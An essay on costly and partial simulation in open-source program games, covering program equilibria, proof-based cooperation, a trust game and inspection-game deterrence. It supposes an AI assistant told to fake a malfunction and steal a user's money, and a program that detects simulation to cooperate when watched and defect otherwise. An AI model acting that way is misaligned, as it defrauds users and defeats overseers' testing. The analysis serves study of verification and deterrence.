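# Costly and partial simulation of opponents in open-source games

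## What does it mean for one program to simulate another?

In an open-source game, or program game, each player submits a computer program to act for it, and every program receives the source code of the others before it picks a move. A program can search its opponent's code for a particular line, try to prove something about what the code will do, or run the code and look at the result. Simulation means running another player's program, or a copy of it, to learn how it will act. Researchers study these games mostly because software now acts for people and firms, and anyone who has a piece of software can copy and run it, which nobody can do with a person. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the same mathematics to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws.

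### The game underneath

Every program game starts from a base game, which consists of the players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered. The base game here is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs from Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

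| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the dilemma with caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must either hand over their cap or keep it. On the scale above, two caps are worth 4, the cap of the preferred colour 3, one's own cap 1 and no cap 0. If Rose hands hers over, Bill gets 4 by keeping his and 3 by giving it away. If she keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it away. Bill should therefore keep his cap whatever Rose does. The same reasoning applies to Rose, so both end up with the colour they like less.

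Bill does not gain by playing a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to several actions, instead of a pure strategy, which picks one for certain. If Rose cooperates with probability p, Bill expects 3p from cooperating and 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 from defecting, so defecting is worth exactly one point more whatever Rose does.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, mutual defection. Other games have equilibria in mixed strategies. A player will mix between two actions only if both give it the same expected payoff, because otherwise it would drop the worse one. This condition is important when players can simulate each other.

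Mutual cooperation is a strict Pareto improvement on mutual defection, meaning every player is better off (3 each rather than 1). A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. Here it is 1, because the worst Rose can do to Bill is defect, and his best response is to defect as well.

### An equilibrium made of code

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how players can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without repeated play, reputation or a court. The solution uses John von Neumann's remark from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

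Two copies of the rule cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the rule defects and the deviating player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, trace the idea to earlier work by R. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998.

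Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result that every achievable combination of payoffs giving each player at least its minimax payoff can arise in some equilibrium. His construction extends the rule above. The common program contains each player's agreed strategy and a punishment that would hold that player to its minimax payoff. If one player's program differs from the agreed text, all the others carry out that player's punishment.

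Readable code makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but does not guarantee it, because the theorem allows other equilibria too. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in Filan's podcast interview *49* (2026) in which one player cooperates all the time and the other only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. The first player still has no reason to deviate, since deviating brings only 1. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because defecting is a best response to a program that defects whatever code it reads.

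### Comparing, proving and running

Comparing texts works only if the programs are exact copies. An extra space breaks the match, and so does writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which describes the same behaviour in another order. Two players who can talk beforehand might agree on one text, but two who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart and for more complicated tasks than this one, probably will not produce the same text.

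A program can instead search for a proof about its opponent. Critch and colleagues study one that checks every possible proof up to some length, cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. When Critch and colleagues asked about a hundred computer science students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. The programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "this program cooperates with its copy". The code guarantees that a proof of the statement would make it true, so a proof exists, and a long enough search finds it. By the same argument, a program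 that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect ends up defecting against its copy.

Proof-based methods are unaffected by spacing or the order of clauses in an opponent's code, but they only work on opponents that one can prove things about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this may be difficult or impossible for a large neural network. Reading the code less formally can lead to mistakes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and models did worse on strategies that use randomness. Stronger models have appeared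 since, so the exact figure matters less than the fact that the researchers had to run the strategies to get the correct answers.

Running the opponent has obvious attractions. It treats two programs that act alike as alike, however differently their authors wrote them, and it works on code that nobody understands. The natural rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma is to run the opponent and do whatever it does. But consider what happens when both players submit that rule:

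```
program A:
    move = run(program B, playing against A)
    return move

program B:
    move = run(program A, playing against B)
    return move
```

A's first line starts a copy of B, whose first line starts a copy of A, and so on. Every copy waits for the one it started, so none reaches its second line. This infinite regress comes from pairing the two programs, not from a fault in either one. Against a program that simply cooperates, A would return an answer at once. Tennenholtz prevented the regress by admitting only programs without loops, which always halt, and a proof search avoids it by stopping at a fixed length. Programs that run each other need some other way to stop.

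### Commitment and credible threats

The regress disappears if only one side simulates, and this case shows how readable code can lead to cooperation. Suppose Alice first submits a program that runs Bob's program and copies its move. Bob reads hers before he submits his own. He gets 3 if his program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so he submits one that cooperates.

Alice has made a commitment by fixing her strategy in advance, where Bob can see it, and leaving him to respond. When the first player chooses knowing that the second will respond in its own best interest, the outcome is a commitment equilibrium (economists call it a Stackelberg equilibrium). Committing to a fixed action would have achieved nothing, because Bob defects whether that action is "cooperate" or "defect". Alice influences Bob's choice by committing to a rule that makes her action depend on his.

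If Alice could still change her mind, she would have reason to break that rule, because once she knew that Bob was going to cooperate, she could get 4 by defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she needs code to make her promise to cooperate credible, but not her threat to defect, since she would defect against a defector anyway. In many other games, the threat is harder to believe. Suppose we add a third action, "scorch", which leaves both players with 0 whatever the other does, and Alice announces that she will scorch if Bob defects. If he does defect, scorching gives her 0 and defecting gives her 1. Bob knows this, so he has no reason to believe her. A threat is credible only if the player who makes it would have reason to carry it out, or no longer has a choice.

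The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem central to the study of conflict in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He observed that a party can strengthen its position by "overtly worsening its own options", as the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on his 2005 award puts it. Reinhard Selten later turned Schelling's ideas about credible threats into formal theory, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005). A program is a convenient way to worsen one's options. If Alice's program is written to scorch when the simulation shows a defection, it scorches whatever she would prefer by then. Conditional retaliation is a response of this kind, which hurts the other player and which a program carries out only after a simulation shows a defection.

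All of this assumes that Alice must run the code that Bob reads. Not every model of simulation lets her commit in this way. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) assume that a player who simulates always makes its best reply to what it learns, which rules out costly retaliation. They acknowledge that this limits where their results apply. Results about simulation therefore depend heavily on whether the simulator can commit to punishing or only to simulating.

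### Simulation in practice

Alice's simulation of Bob was free, instantaneous and perfectly informative, unlike real simulation. Someone has to pay for the programmer, the computer and the test environment, so Alice may prefer to save the money and trust Bob blindly. Simulation also takes time, and a correct prediction can arrive too late to be worth much. Fortnow accounts for this delay by multiplying the payoffs by a factor slightly below one for every step a program computes.

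The simulator may get incomplete information. For the program that cooperates 60% of the time, pure-strategy simulation reveals the move its coin flip will produce, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the 60% probability. Alice can learn no more than that probability unless she can reproduce Bob's source of randomness. Bob can also influence how much she learns. He might obscure the code on purpose, as Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) note in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, or make it easier to read if he wants her trust. He may also have innocent reasons to withhold parts of it. Kovařík and colleagues remark that showing one has no plans to betray somebody should not require handing over the password to one's bank account.

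A simulation can also give the wrong answer. The simulated program has to behave as it would in the real game, but a capable enough program might be able to tell the two apart, then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Kovarik and colleagues treat this as a serious practical objection to their own model. Also, when both players simulate each other, the chain of simulations ends only if some copy acts without simulating its opponent. In Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), each program cooperates outright with a small probability, which ends the chain, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the resulting move.

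Most of these limits push towards simulating less often. The central question about costly and partial simulation is whether a program can still make defection unprofitable if it runs its opponent only some of the time and retaliates when it finds a defection. Schelling's work gives some reason for hope, since he argued that uncertain retaliation can be more credible and more efficient than certain retaliation. But he was writing against the background of the nuclear arms race, about retaliation for attacks that everyone can see. A program that did not simulate its opponent does not know whether there was a defection to retaliate against. And if the threat works, the costly simulations it does run will find only cooperation, which gives its owner a continuing reason to stop running them.

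## What happens when one player can pay to simulate the other?

Kovařík and colleagues (2023) worked out how the temptation to stop paying for simulations affects play in a simple setting where only one player can simulate and every simulation has the same price.

A simulation game starts from any two-player base game and gives the first player one extra action, "simulate". If she chooses it, she learns which action the other player will take and plays her best reply. Both players then get their base-game payoffs for those two actions, minus the simulation cost c for the first player. A simulation game has Nash equilibria like any other game.

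The simulation is always correct, and the simulated player either does not find out about it or cannot react to it. The simulator cannot commit to retaliation that would lower her own payoff. She also cannot commit to simulating, so she pays for a simulation only if she expects to gain from it.

In this model, the follower has to pay to see what the leader has done, and the leader does not know whether the follower has paid. In the usual economic models of commitment, the follower always sees what the leader has done.

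### A trust game with a $7,000 simulation

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant does its job, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble could instruct it to fake a malfunction and siphon off all $150,000. To win Alice's trust, Bobble shares part of the source code, and for $7,000 she can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox and see what it will do. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

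| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

The bottom row follows from the other two. If the simulation shows cooperation, Alice trusts Bobble and gets 25 − 7 = 18. If it shows a defection, she walks out and loses only the fee.

Without the bottom row, Alice walks out and both players get 0. If there is any chance that she will trust Bobble, the company does better by defecting, so she does not trust it.

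An arrangement where Alice always simulates and Bobble always cooperates is unstable, even though it would leave both players much better off than no deal. If Alice simulates every time, Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. But if Alice expects Bobble to cooperate, she can save the simulation fee by trusting it blindly, which gets her 25 instead of 18. Bobble can then get 150 by defecting.

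There is an equilibrium in which both players mix. Let s be the probability that Alice simulates, and suppose she trusts blindly the rest of the time. Let q be the probability that Bobble defects. Cooperating gives Bobble 25 whether or not Alice simulates. Defecting gives it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Bobble will mix only if the two are equally good:

25 = 150(1 − s), so 1 − s = 1/6 and s = 5/6.

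Alice will mix only if trusting blindly and simulating are equally good for her:

25(1 − q) − 100q = 25(1 − q) − 7, so 100q = 7 and q = 7/100.

Simulating saves Alice 100 when Bobble defects, and it costs 7 every time. The expected saving equals the cost when Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice's expected payoff is then 25 × 0.93 − 100 × 0.07 = 16.25, which is better than walking out. Bobble's expected payoff is 25.

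Each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs. Alice simulates five times in six because that rate makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the fee does not affect this rate. Bobble defects 7% of the time because that is just often enough to make the programmer worth hiring.

Among 600 customers in Alice's position, on average 500 simulate and 100 trust blindly. Bobble defects on 42 of them. Simulation catches 35 of these defections, and the other 7 succeed. Bobble makes 558 × 25 = 13,950 from honest deals and 7 × 150 = 1,050 from successful defections, for a total of 15,000, or 25 per customer, the same as it would make by being honest with everyone.

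The customers do less well. Each would get 25 if Bobble were honest and they had no need to check, so the equilibrium costs each of them 8.75. Fees account for about 5.83 of this. The remaining 2.92 comes from Bobble's defections, half from deals that fell through after a simulation and half from thefts. Simulating some of the time deters Bobble from always defecting, but Bobble still defects sometimes, and the simulator bears the whole cost.

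### Changing the fee

The same equations work for other values of c. The simulation probability stays at 5/6, because c does not appear in Bobble's condition. Alice's condition becomes 100q = c, so Bobble defects with probability c/100. Alice's payoff is 25 − 125q = 25 − 1.25c, so she loses $1,250 for every extra $1,000 on the fee. She pays the fee only five times in six, but Bobble also defects more often when it is higher.

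Her payoff reaches zero at a fee of $20,000 (c = 20). Above that fee, she would rather walk out than play her part in this equilibrium, so the equilibrium no longer exists.

| Simulation cost c | Simulation probability s | Defection probability q | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff | Lowest q at which Alice always walks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 | 96% |
| 7 | 5/6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 | 72% |
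| 15 | 5/6 | 15% | 6.25 | 25 | 40% |
| 20 | 5/6 | 20% | 0 | 25 | 20% |

The last column belongs to a different equilibrium, in which no deal takes place. If Alice is convinced that Bobble will defect, she has no reason to pay $7,000 to confirm it, so she walks out. Bobble then gets 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to change either. Bobble doesn't have to defect every time. Simulating would earn Alice 25(1 − q) − 7, which is negative if Bobble's defection rate q is above 72%, so any rate from there upwards keeps her away. As simulation gets cheaper, Bobble has to defect more often to keep her from checking, but the equilibrium still exists as long as simulation costs her something.

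Both players prefer the first equilibrium, so they might well reach it if they can talk beforehand. But the second can persist even when Bobble is not indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Suppose Alice nearly always walks out but occasionally engages by mistake. On those occasions, cooperating gives Bobble 25, while defecting gives it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing otherwise. If more than one in six of her mistakes are blind trust, Bobble is better off defecting and her suspicion is justified, so making simulation available allows trust but does not guarantee it.

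### What the simulation is worth

Much of this carries over to other games through what Kovařík and colleagues call the value of information of simulation. This is the simulator's expected payoff if she could see the other player's action before choosing her own, minus the best expected payoff she could get knowing only the probability of each action. It does not include the fee for simulating.

In the trust game, an informed Alice would get 25 whenever Bobble cooperates and 0 otherwise, or 25(1 − q) on average. If q is below 20%, an uninformed Alice does best to trust, so the information saves her the 100 she would have lost to each defection and is worth 100q. If q is above 20%, she does best to walk out, so the information is worth 25(1 − q) because it lets her pick out the honest deals. The value is zero when q is 0 or 100%, since she already knows what Bobble will do, and it peaks at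 20 when q is 20%. The simulation is therefore never worth more than $20,000 to her, which is another way to see why the simulation equilibrium ends there.

In any simulation game, if the simulator simulates sometimes but not always, the value of information must equal the simulation cost c. If it were lower, she would never simulate, and if it were higher, she would always simulate. This limits deterrence, because a player who never defects gives the simulator nothing to find out. The value of information is then zero, and nobody would pay for the simulation that keeps that player honest. So when simulation is costly and the simulator uses it only some of the time, the simulated player must stay unpredictable enough to make it worth paying for.

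In some games, however, always simulating is stable. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who sees the opponent's move in advance always wins. If the opponent chooses at random and the fee is below 1, she will pay it every time. The opponent loses with any move, and so has no reason to favour one. Bobble, by contrast, has a clear best action when it expects to be simulated, and taking that action removes the reason to simulate.

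### How equilibria change with the cost

The constant 5/6 in the table illustrates a general result. Every base game has finitely many values of the simulation cost c, called breakpoints, at which the set of equilibria can change in kind. Between two neighbouring breakpoints, any equilibrium can be followed as c varies, with the simulator's strategy staying the same and the simulated player's probabilities changing linearly with c.

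The reason is the same as for Alice and Bobble. The simulated player does not pay the fee, so changing it does not affect what keeps that player indifferent, and the simulator's strategy must stay the same. But a fee of c reduces the simulator's payoff from simulating by c, so the other player has to make simulation more valuable by the same amount. Since expected payoffs are linear in probabilities, the other player's probabilities change linearly with c.

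Between breakpoints, lowering the price of simulation does not change how often a player simulates. In the trust game, lowering the fee from $15,000 to $1,000 leaves Alice simulating five times in six but reduces Bobble's defection rate from 15% to 1%. Alice's simulation rate therefore does not show the effect of the lower fee.

A game can have many breakpoints, as Kovařík and colleagues show with an example in which Alice and Bob want to meet at a café in Paris but have to choose separately. Suppose there are two cafés, and meeting is worth 3 to Alice at the first and 6 at the second. In one equilibrium, Bob goes to the first with probability 2/3, so either café gives Alice an expected payoff of 2. If she knew where Bob was going, she would get 3 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 = 4, so the information is worth 2. This equilibrium exists only if the simulation fee is at least 2, because with a lower fee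 she would rather simulate Bob than guess. With more cafés, there is an equilibrium of this kind for every group of two or more (1,013 groups for ten cafés), and each generally has a different value of information and so a different breakpoint.

Likewise, an equilibrium of any base game remains an equilibrium of the simulation game exactly when c is at least the value of information in that equilibrium. If the simulated player uses a pure strategy, that value is zero, so the equilibrium remains at any nonnegative c. This is why it is still an equilibrium for Alice to walk out on a Bobble that is certain to defect, however little the programmer charges.

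At very high costs nobody simulates, and the simulation game has the same equilibria as the base game. This always happens once c exceeds the simulator's highest possible payoff minus the payoff she can guarantee herself without simulating. For Alice this difference is 25 − 0 = 25, although she stops simulating once c exceeds 20.

If c is negative, so that somebody pays the simulator to simulate, she always does, and the outcome is a commitment equilibrium with the simulated player as the leader. In the trust game, even a tiny subsidy would make Bobble cooperate every time and would remove the equilibrium in which Alice walks out. Bobble would gladly pay a small subsidy to get 25 instead of 0, but Kovařík and colleagues (2024) doubt that this would work in practice. A subsidized simulator is tempted to simulate less thoroughly and keep some of the money, so careful simulation still costs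 her something.

Between these extremes, in equilibria at low positive costs, each player has a baseline action, such as "trust" and "cooperate" in the trust game, and the simulator's baseline is a best reply to the other player's. The simulator mixes her baseline with simulating, and the simulated player mixes its own with a deviation. In the trust game, the deviation is a defection that benefits the simulated player if the simulator doesn't simulate and hurts it if she does. The deviation can also be one that hurts the simulated player unless the simulator simulates. If the payoffs contain no coincidences, such as two outcomes worth exactly the same to a player, then at low enough costs no player mixes more than two actions.

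### Leaders whose moves are costly to observe

Economists had met the same difficulty two decades earlier, in games where a leader moves first and would benefit if a follower saw the move. In *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Várdy (2004) studied the case where the follower has to pay a small amount to see it. The leader corresponds to the simulated player and the follower to the simulator. In pure-strategy equilibria, the leader loses the entire benefit of moving first, however small the payment. With mixed strategies, the leader can recover it if the payment is small enough.

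*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) has a small example that helps show why. Two firms sell the same product. The leader chooses a normal or high output, and the follower chooses a normal or low one. The leader's profit is listed first.

| | Follower: normal | Follower: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: normal** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Leader: high** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

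If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with normal output whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is also normal output, so both get 6. If the follower can see the leader's choice for free, the leader chooses high output, the follower cuts back, and the leader gets 7, a gain of 1 from being able to commit.

If the follower can pay c to look at the leader's choice, we can solve the game in the same way as the trust game. If the leader always chooses high output, the follower knows this without looking and saves the fee. But then the leader could switch to normal output without the follower noticing, and get 10 instead of 7. Even with a fee of one cent, the only equilibrium in pure strategies is for both to choose normal output, with the follower not looking and each getting 6.

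When the fee c is below 2/3, there are also two equilibria in mixed strategies. In one, the follower looks three quarters of the time and otherwise assumes high output and cuts back. The leader then always earns 7 from high output and earns 6 × 3/4 + 10 × 1/4 = 7 on average from normal output. The leader chooses normal output with probability c/2, which is just often enough to make looking worth the fee, because the follower gets 6 instead of 4 each time it catches normal output. The leader's expected profit is 7, the same as when observation is free. As with Alice, the fee does not affect how often the follower looks.

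In the other equilibrium, the follower looks two thirds of the time and otherwise chooses normal output. The leader mostly chooses normal output too, but with probability c chooses high output, hoping the follower will look. High output earns the leader 7 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 6, no more than normal output. So only some mixed equilibria restore the value of commitment.

### When the leader cannot mix

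In the trust game, Bobble is willing to randomise because both of its actions are equally good in equilibrium. Some leaders cannot be indifferent in this way. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests in which two sides, such as lobbying groups, spend effort to win a prize, and the second can pay to see how much the first has spent. Effort can take any value, and each extra unit raises the chance of winning by less than the one before. The leader therefore has exactly one best level of effort, whatever it expects the follower to do. The leader chooses that level, and the follower can work out what it is, so the follower has no reason to pay to look. The game has no mixed equilibria, and the leader gets exactly what it would have got if both sides had moved at once.

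Tournaments turn out differently. In a long jump contest, for example, the second jumper sees how far the first one jumped but not how hard she tried. Because luck affects the distance, seeing it is useful even to a follower who has correctly guessed the leader's effort. The follower will therefore pay to see the distance if the fee is small enough, and the leader keeps the full advantage of going first.

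This suggests that the value of simulation depends on whether the opponent's action is still uncertain. In the trust game, it is uncertain because Bobble occasionally defects. If Bobble could choose from a continuous range of actions with a single best one, it might have no reason to randomise, and partial simulation could fail altogether. Morgan and Várdy (2013) extended the negative result to many standard models of competition between firms.

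But they also found that commitment regains its value if players are not assumed to be perfectly rational. In quantal-response equilibrium, for instance, players choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes, which makes the leader worth observing.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer make a broader argument along the same lines. Information about the leader's move is useless to a follower only if she is certain what the leader has done, and people nearly always have some doubt about another person's preferences, beliefs or rationality. Followers will therefore pay something to look, and leaders have a reason to behave as if they might be observed. This seems right to me as a criticism of results that hold for arbitrarily small fees, but it does not settle what happens at a given fee, since the follower's doubt has to be large enough to justify paying it.

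Suppose that in the trust game, 3% of Bobble's assistants would take the money because of a fault Bobble doesn't know about. Even if Bobble never defects on purpose, simulation is worth $100,000 × 0.03 = $3,000 to Alice. At a fee of $2,000 she simulates every time, and Bobble, knowing this, never defects on purpose. This arrangement was unstable before, but it is now stable because Alice has a reason to check that does not depend on Bobble's intentions. At a fee of $7,000, the faults alone don't make simulation worth the fee. Bobble also defects on purpose about 4% of the time, which raises the value of simulation to $7,000, and Alice goes back to simulating five times in six.

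*An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Várdy, 2004) studied the game with costly observation in the laboratory. Such experiments can test a prediction of the mixed equilibria, that within a range of fees, followers look equally often whether the fee is high or low. The prediction would be contradicted if followers looked less often as the fee rose within that range.

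In one version of the two-firm example, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer let chance decide whether the follower sees the leader's output, at no cost to the follower. If the probability of seeing it is above 3/4, the leader always chooses high output and gets the full benefit of commitment. Partial observation is therefore enough when its rate is fixed. The trouble arises when the follower can save money by looking less often, and a simulator who could commit to a rate in advance would avoid it.

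## How often must a program simulate for its retaliation to deter?

In the trust game, Alice can skip the simulation whenever she expects Bobble to cooperate, and Bobble knows this. Suppose she instead submits a program to act for her, and Bobble reads it before deciding how to instruct its assistant. With probability s, the program simulates the assistant and walks out if the simulated assistant defects. Otherwise, it trusts the assistant without simulating it. Kovařík and colleagues do not solve this version, since their simulator cannot commit to a simulation rate, but solving it takes only one inequality.

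### The deterrence threshold

Let g be what the simulated player gains from an unnoticed defection and l what it loses from a detected one, both compared with cooperating. A defector gains g with probability 1 − s and loses l with probability s, so defecting does not pay as long as

(1 − s)g ≤ sl, which means s ≥ g/(g + l).

Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, 150 from an unnoticed defection and 0 from a detected one. His gain from an unnoticed defection, g, is therefore 125, and his loss from a detected one, l, is 25, so the program must simulate with probability at least 125/150 = 5/6. Alice simulates with the same probability, 5/6, in the mixed equilibrium without a program.

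As in that equilibrium, the fee does not affect the simulation rate, only whether deterrence is worth paying for. Simulating five times in six costs Alice 5c/6 on average, and an honest Bobble earns her $25,000, so she gains at any fee below $30,000. Without a program, she stopped simulating at a fee of $20,000.

At exactly 5/6, Bobble has no reason to prefer cooperating, and theorists treat this tie differently. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) points out that the inspected player complies in equilibrium, because an inspector who expected anything else would raise the rate very slightly. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how an agency should audit claims for benefits or credit, and assumes that claimants settle every tie in the way that is worst for the agency. In one example, a claimant entitled to 1 can claim 2 and risk a penalty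 of 4, so lying is worth 2 − 4p if the agency audits such claims with probability p. At a rate of exactly 1/4, lying and honesty are equally good, so claimants lie, while at any higher rate they tell the truth. The agency wants the lowest rate that prevents lying, but none exists, because any rate above 1/4 could be slightly lower and still work.

If Alice's program simulates 84% of the time, Bobble strictly prefers to cooperate, and Alice pays only about $47 more per play than she would at the threshold.

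### Punishing harder and simulating less

Walking out is a mild response, since it only denies Bobble the deal. Suppose Bobble also has to leave a deposit with a third party, and Alice's program can cancel it. If a detected defector ends up at −100 instead of 0, l rises from 25 to 125, and the threshold falls to 125/250 = 1/2. If the defector ends up at −1,100, l rises to 1,125, and simulating one time in ten is enough. The table gives the average simulation cost for a fee of $7,000, and Alice's payoff if Bobble cooperates.

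| Payoff of a detected defector | Loss l | Threshold s | Average bill | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5/6 | $5,833 | 19.2 |
| −100 | 125 | 1/2 | $3,500 | 21.5 |
| −1,100 | 1,125 | 1/10 | $700 | 24.3 |

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, find the same trade-off in a model of lenders and admissions offices whose applicants can fake some of the information they submit. Applicants respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the stakes, where the stakes are the difference between getting away with a fake and getting caught. For Bobble the stakes are g + l, and the product in every row of the table (5/6 × 150, 1/2 × 250 and 1/10 × 1,250) is 125, which is what Bobble stands to gain by defecting.

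In one of their examples, a rejected applicant can meet the lender's threshold by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by faking a report of assets, which costs 0.2. The stakes are 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant fakes. If it detects 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. The lender could get the same result by leaving detection at 5% and raising the stakes to 16, if the law allowed it.

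### What the commitment is worth

With the rate fixed at 5/6 and Bobble honest, Alice earns 25 − 7 × 5/6, or about 19.2, compared with 16.25 when she could not commit. The difference of about 2.9 equals what she used to lose from Bobble's defections. She still simulates as often as before, even though Bobble no longer defects.

Von Stengel proves that, in a class of inspection games with two actions for each player, an inspector who can commit should inspect at the same rate as in the mixed equilibrium. The inspected player's payoff stays the same, and the inspector's rises because the violations stop.

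Commitment also removes the equilibrium in which Alice always walks out. Once Bobble has read a program that will deal with it and simulate 84% of the time, cooperating is its only best response.

The value of commitment grows as retaliation gets harsher. Suppose Alice cannot commit, and a court fines any company that a simulation exposes, which leaves Bobble at −1,100. Bobble is now indifferent between cooperating and defecting when Alice simulates 10% of the time, so she simulates at that rate in equilibrium. But a simulation still costs her 7 and saves her 100 when Bobble defects, so Bobble still defects 7% of the time. Among 600 customers in her position, 60 now simulate instead of 500. Bobble defects on 42 of the 600, and about 38 of these defections succeed, compared with 7 under the milder retaliation. The customers' extra losses to theft cancel out their savings on simulation fees,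 so each still ends up with 16.25. If Alice can fix the simulation rate in code, the same fine raises her payoff to 24.3.

Das and colleagues prove that, in their auditing model, an agency that commits to its audit rates can only benefit from higher penalties or cheaper audits.

The court in this example punishes Bobble at no cost to Alice. If she had to pay for the retaliation herself, the threat would be credible only if it were written into her program. Threatening retaliation that would cost her $500,000 costs her nothing as long as Bobble never defects and the simulation never errs.

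People can also commit without readable code. A tax authority has the same problem as Alice, because once taxpayers expect audits and file honestly, it would like to save the money. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government can solve this by delegating audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. The government then does as well as if it could commit fully to an audit policy, and better than if it ran the audits itself and committed only to the same totals. Alice's program is like the manager because it carries out the policy regardless of the fee.

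### Higher fines and fewer inspections

Game theorists study these incentives as inspection games. According to Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, the field began in the 1960s with arms control and disarmament, and it has since spread to areas such as tax audits, fare evasion and pollution. A standard result is that if the inspector cannot commit, a higher penalty reduces inspections and leaves violations unchanged, as happened with Alice under the court's fine. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", because each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

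*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced a laboratory design for testing this odd prediction. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two such experiments with 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. They then played 30 rounds in changing groups of four, in which two people could steal from each other and each of the two had an inspector. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector gave up 5 points to inspect and received 10 if the inspection uncovered a theft. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

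In equilibrium, the inspection rate is the gain from theft divided by the punishment, so it should have fallen from 5/6 (83%) to 5/25 (20%). This ratio is also the deterrence threshold, since the punishment must cancel the thief's gain before it causes a loss. The theft rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch, which is 50% under both punishments.

The harsher punishment reduced both inspections and thefts. When the punishment was low, people inspected less and stole more than the theory predicts, and when it was high, they inspected more and stole less than it predicts. Inspections fell under the harsher punishment, but by less than predicted, so thieves had good reason to steal less. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because their strategic reasoning is limited. If they are right, harsher punishment could fail to deter software that calculates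 its equilibrium strategy exactly, and a fixed inspection rate would matter more for programs than for people.

Newer evidence suggests that human inspectors depart even further from the theory. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, had 675 people play a one-shot game in which one player could take 1,500 points meant for charity. An enforcer paid for a detection probability between 25% and 85%. The potential taker knew the sanction, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the detection probability. When somebody had deliberately chosen the sanction, enforcers picked higher detection probabilities at higher sanctions.

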